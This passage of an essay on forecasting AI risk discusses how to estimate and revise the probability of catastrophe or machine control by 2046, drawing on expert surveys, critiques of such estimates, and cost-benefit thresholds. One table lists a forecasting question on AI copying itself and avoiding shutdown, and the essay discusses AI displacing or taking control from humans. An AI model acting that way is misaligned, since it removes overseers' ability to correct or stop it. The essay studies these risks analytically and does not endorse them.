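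LEAP's forecasts of an AI catastrophe cast doubt on the assumption of a constant risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that, if AI progress is rapid, the panel's median expert gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050 and 10% by 2100. At a constant yearly rate, 10% by 2100 would mean only 3.4% by 2050. The experts' answers instead imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that. At those rates, the risk by 2046 is 4.2%, which is 1.5 times the 2.8% from the constant rate.

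If progress is slow, the implied risk is instead about 0.02% a year until 2030, rises to nearly 0.05% a year until 2050 and then falls back to 0.02%. The total by 2046 is about 0.8%. Forecasters should therefore avoid converting a forecast for a distant date when the same survey also gives one for a nearer date.

### Weighting slow and rapid progress

LEAP's figures for 2050 are 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. To get an overall figure, a forecaster has to decide how likely each kind of progress is. If those were the only two possibilities, the results would be:

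| Chance of rapid progress | Overall chance of AI catastrophe by 2050 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 3.0% |
| 75% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% |

Whatever weights the forecaster chooses, the answer stays between 1% and 5%. The method looks more precise than Laplace's rule only because the forecaster has accepted the experts' two risk estimates without question.

Progress could also be moderate. *Introducing LEAP* originally gave a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, though the meaning of these numbers is disputed. Taken as probabilities, they leave 49% for moderate progress. If the risk under moderate progress is between 1% and 5%, the overall risk is between 1.9% and 3.9%. The speed of AI progress in 2026 is a reason to put more weight on the rapid scenario than the panel did in 2025.

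Combining medians like this is only approximate. Here is an invented panel of three experts:

| | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Chance of rapid progress | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1% | 2% | 10% | 1.1% |
| Expert B | 0.1% | 5% | 50% | 2.6% |
| Expert C | 3% | 20% | 80% | 16.6% |

The median answers are 1%, 5% and 50%, which combine to 3.0%. The median of the experts' own overall estimates is 2.6%, and the mean is 6.8%. People who are more worried often give high answers to all three questions. Combining the medians does not account for this, so it is better to do the calculation for each person before combining the results. To estimate AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the share for each respondent and then took the median, which was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

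LEAP also defines catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of humanity, which is different from domination. A forecaster who starts from a 3% risk of catastrophe must also estimate how often such a catastrophe would leave machines in control and how likely machines are to gain control without one. If these estimates are 30% and 1%, the chance of machine control is 0.30 × 3% + 1%, or 1.9%. No survey has asked for either number, so the forecaster has to rely on arguments about control.

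### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on figures like these. They describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic and argue that each fails for existential risk from AI.

Forecasters can base a probability on past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing like human extinction through AI has ever happened. They can also use a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from giant asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects size to frequency, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In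 the XPT, the 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters. Public statements vary even more. Axios reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. People who give such figures do not all mean the same thing by "doom".

A good track record does not show that a forecaster judges tiny risks well, in their view, because ordinary questions hardly test whether someone exaggerates them. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but the second never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second forecaster is worse under the logarithmic score, and around a trillion under the Brier score.

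These numbers are so large partly because only one event in a hundred in the example has a true probability below 1%. A test made up entirely of very improbable events would need far fewer questions. Suppose one forecaster gives each event a probability of 1% and another gives each one in a million. If none of about 300 independent events happened, the result would favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1. It would still be hard to find 300 such questions that resemble a machine takeover.

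Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI is very powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number near the top of their range. Their footnote qualifies this last point, since the forecaster's best report is the weighted average of their range. Someone who is 90% sure that a risk is 0.1% and otherwise believes it is 10% should report about 1.1%. That is well above the value they consider most likely, but it is the right number for weighing costs against expected losses.

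Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor call some policies helpful "even if the risk is negligible", and readers will interpret "negligible" differently. Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, also argued that numbers let people follow how opinion changes. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, commentators contradicted one another, while the Metaculus estimate rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. This forecast of an uncertain event was useful, but it looked only weeks ahead, Russia was visibly preparing, and there were many earlier invasions to compare it with. It does little to show that a forecast of machine control in 2046 would be as useful.

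Aryeh Englander replied differently in the comments on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, arguing that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either. Englander agreed that policies should help if the risk is low, but added that they should also help if it is high.

The objection is strongest against a government that picks one number, such as 5%, and bases an expensive policy on it. It is weaker against using probabilities to find out which assumptions people disagree about. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasts as academic work, and they support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, for which people can build a track record.

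### When the exact figure matters

Whether an unreliable estimate is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose that a government values the loss from a machine takeover at $100 trillion, roughly one year of the world's output, and is considering measures that would each halve the risk. A measure is worth its cost if:

risk × 0.5 × $100 trillion > cost

A safety programme that costs $10 billion passes this test if the risk is above 0.02%. Every estimate in the table for Laplace's rule is above that level, ranging from 0.2% to 80%. The sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, which converts to about 0.03% over twenty years and is also above the threshold. People who disagree widely about the risk should therefore give the same advice, and spending months on a better estimate would be pointless.

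A long slowdown of AI development that costs $2 trillion is worth it only if the risk of takeover is above 4%. A forecaster who puts the risk at 1% should oppose the slowdown, since its expected benefit is $0.5 trillion, and one who puts it at 10% should support it, since the expected benefit is $5 trillion. If the results of the scenario weighting were risks of takeover, some would be above 4% and others below.

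The other two numbers matter just as much. If the government values the loss a hundred times as highly to account for future generations, even the slowdown is justified at a risk of 0.04%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the extreme version of this argument to Pascal's wager, because an infinite loss would justify any cost at any probability above zero. They also argue that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If they are right, a higher probability of takeover weakens the case for restrictions. Two governments could agree on the probability but act in opposite ways because they disagree about what a measure would achieve.

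Some measures help even if the risk of takeover is zero. Better computer security at AI companies, for example, also protects them against ordinary thieves. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on such measures. Englander argues that these measures may be too weak if the risk turns out to be high.

### What would change people's minds

A forecaster should decide in advance which events would change the estimate. A useful forecasting question resolves within a few years and gets different answers from people who disagree about the long-term risk. Its answer should also change somebody's estimate of that risk, which is surprisingly hard to achieve.

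In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked their concerned and sceptical participants to look for such questions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table lists some of the questions they considered, all for 2030. The last two columns give the median estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer is yes and if it is no.

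| Question | Chance of yes: concerned | Chance of yes: sceptics | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their view of AI risk | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Leading alignment researchers change their view | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
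| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI robotics reaches a set milestone | 20% | 5% | 25% / 20% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

A yes to the question about METR would give a likelihood ratio of 25 to 1 in favour of the concerned group's forecast, and the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold. A no would give a ratio of only about 1.3 to 1 in favour of the sceptics.

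The robotics question also divides the two sides, by 4 to 1 if the answer is yes. But by the study's measure, learning the answer would be worth essentially nothing to the median sceptic. Progress in robotics would show that the concerned group had judged the technology better, but not that machines would turn against people.

Asked whether AI would solve new mathematical problems, the sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group. The proofs of 2026 are the kind of event the question describes, but both groups had said that a positive answer would barely change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The median member of either group would not have revised their estimate at all in response to near-term economic growth or AI-written apps.

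Many of the most informative questions were about other people's opinions. Relying on these questions is reasonable if those people would change their minds only in response to new evidence, but the questions don't identify that evidence. This approach could also fail if each group waited for the other to change its opinion first.

The discussions brought little agreement. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release, not to the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement. Both groups also thought very capable AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance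 in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%.

The two groups started with different views of the world. The sceptics expected it to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group thought of how the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of many large mammals.

Another question in the study comes unusually close to the claim about robots. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants estimated the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force deciding the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Such a shift need not be bad, and might include people willingly leaving decisions to AI.

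If we assume that displacement is as likely as not by these years, and that its yearly chance is constant, the chance of displacement within twenty years is about 47% for the concerned group and 3% for the sceptics. The sceptics' 3% is much higher than the 0.12% chance they gave for catastrophe by 2100. So a person can be almost certain that AI will not destroy humanity this century and still have reason to put the chance of machine control by 2046 at a few per cent.

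### Finding better questions

Questions designed to help forecasters revise a probability do so better than popular ones. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how much they would learn about the risk of extinction from some of these questions and from some of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. The exact factor is very uncertain because there were only eight judges.

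One of the best new questions concerns a loss of power that falls far short of a takeover. It resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in any country do at least one of several things, such as:

- freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for over a year
- preventing at least 5% of adults of voting age from taking part in a national election
- restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months or more

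Learning the answer to the question about lost powers would give the superforecasters, on average, 3.6% as much information as learning whether AI will cause extinction. The figure for a popular question about whether a machine will pass a version of the Turing test was only 0.3%. The question about lost powers suits the claim about robots better than most because it concerns what machines do to people's rights, regardless of how the machines score on tests.

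Questions on forecasting websites can still help with the physical side of the claim. In Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers*, 35 forecasters predict how employment in these jobs in the United States will change from its 2025 level. One reason listed there for employment holding up in 2030 is that humanoid and four-legged robots are not yet ready for mass use. Another listed consideration is that companies may be able to rent robots cheaply by 2035. Official job figures will settle the question, so no panel has to judge the outcome. But a fall in employment would not by itself show that robots dominate humans, because a recession could cause it, and even a warehouse full of robots may be entirely under its owner's control.

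Some questions get a high probability because their criteria are easy to meet. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a Metaculus question about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, to which over 1,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 96%. The criterion is success in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They agree with the forecast, but think that success in these exams would not even show whether AI could replace workers.

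### Making a revision

Once a forecaster has chosen a question, revising the estimate is simple. A forecaster might give irreversible machine control by 2046 a 3% chance and watch for a sharp fall in manual employment by 2035. They judge that such a fall has a 60% chance if the world is heading for machine control and a 20% chance if it is not. If employment falls sharply, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3, and the estimate rises from 3% to about 8.5%. If it does not, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or one half, and the estimate drops to about 1.5%.

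It is important to write down the 60% and the 20% before the answer is known, because afterwards a worried person can easily persuade themselves that the fall was a clear warning, and a sceptic can as easily decide that it was only a recession.

On these figures, the overall chance of a sharp fall in employment is 21%, so the two possible new estimates average 3% when weighted by their chances. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal that average. Someone who says 2% today but sees an 80% chance of saying 4% next year and a 20% chance of saying 1% should say 3.4% now.

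### Predictable changes of mind

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have changed direction twice since 2023. In 2023 and 2024, most of the well-known forecasters who revised their dates moved them earlier. During 2025, most moved them later, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Between January and April 2026, those who revised their dates moved them earlier again. The comparison is rough, since these forecasters define AGI differently and some have changed their definitions.

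LEAP gives a cleaner comparison because the same people answered the same question twice. A panel's average can shift when its membership changes, even if nobody has changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters on Silver's scale of AI's importance by 2040, on which the rise of humans is level 10. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individual forecasts hardly changed, though about 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level.

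New evidence can support an earlier or a later date, so a consistent forecaster should sometimes move their prediction in each direction. A change that the forecaster could have predicted is a warning sign. If someone noticed in April 2026 that each new model had made them expect AGI sooner, and thought the next model would do the same, they had a reason to move their date earlier at once.

A run of revisions in one direction is only weak evidence of this mistake. If each revision is equally likely to move the forecast earlier or later, four in a row will go the same way one time in eight. Many forecasters moving together adds little further evidence, because they were all reacting to the same few models.

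Forecasts of a rare event with a fixed deadline should usually fall gradually, because each quiet year leaves less time for it to happen. Occasional large increases balance this decline. If the yearly risk is constant, a forecaster who gives machine control a 3% chance by the end of 2046 should say about 2.9% after one quiet year and 1.5% after ten. A forecaster who still says 3% in 2036 has doubled their estimate of the yearly risk, perhaps without noticing.
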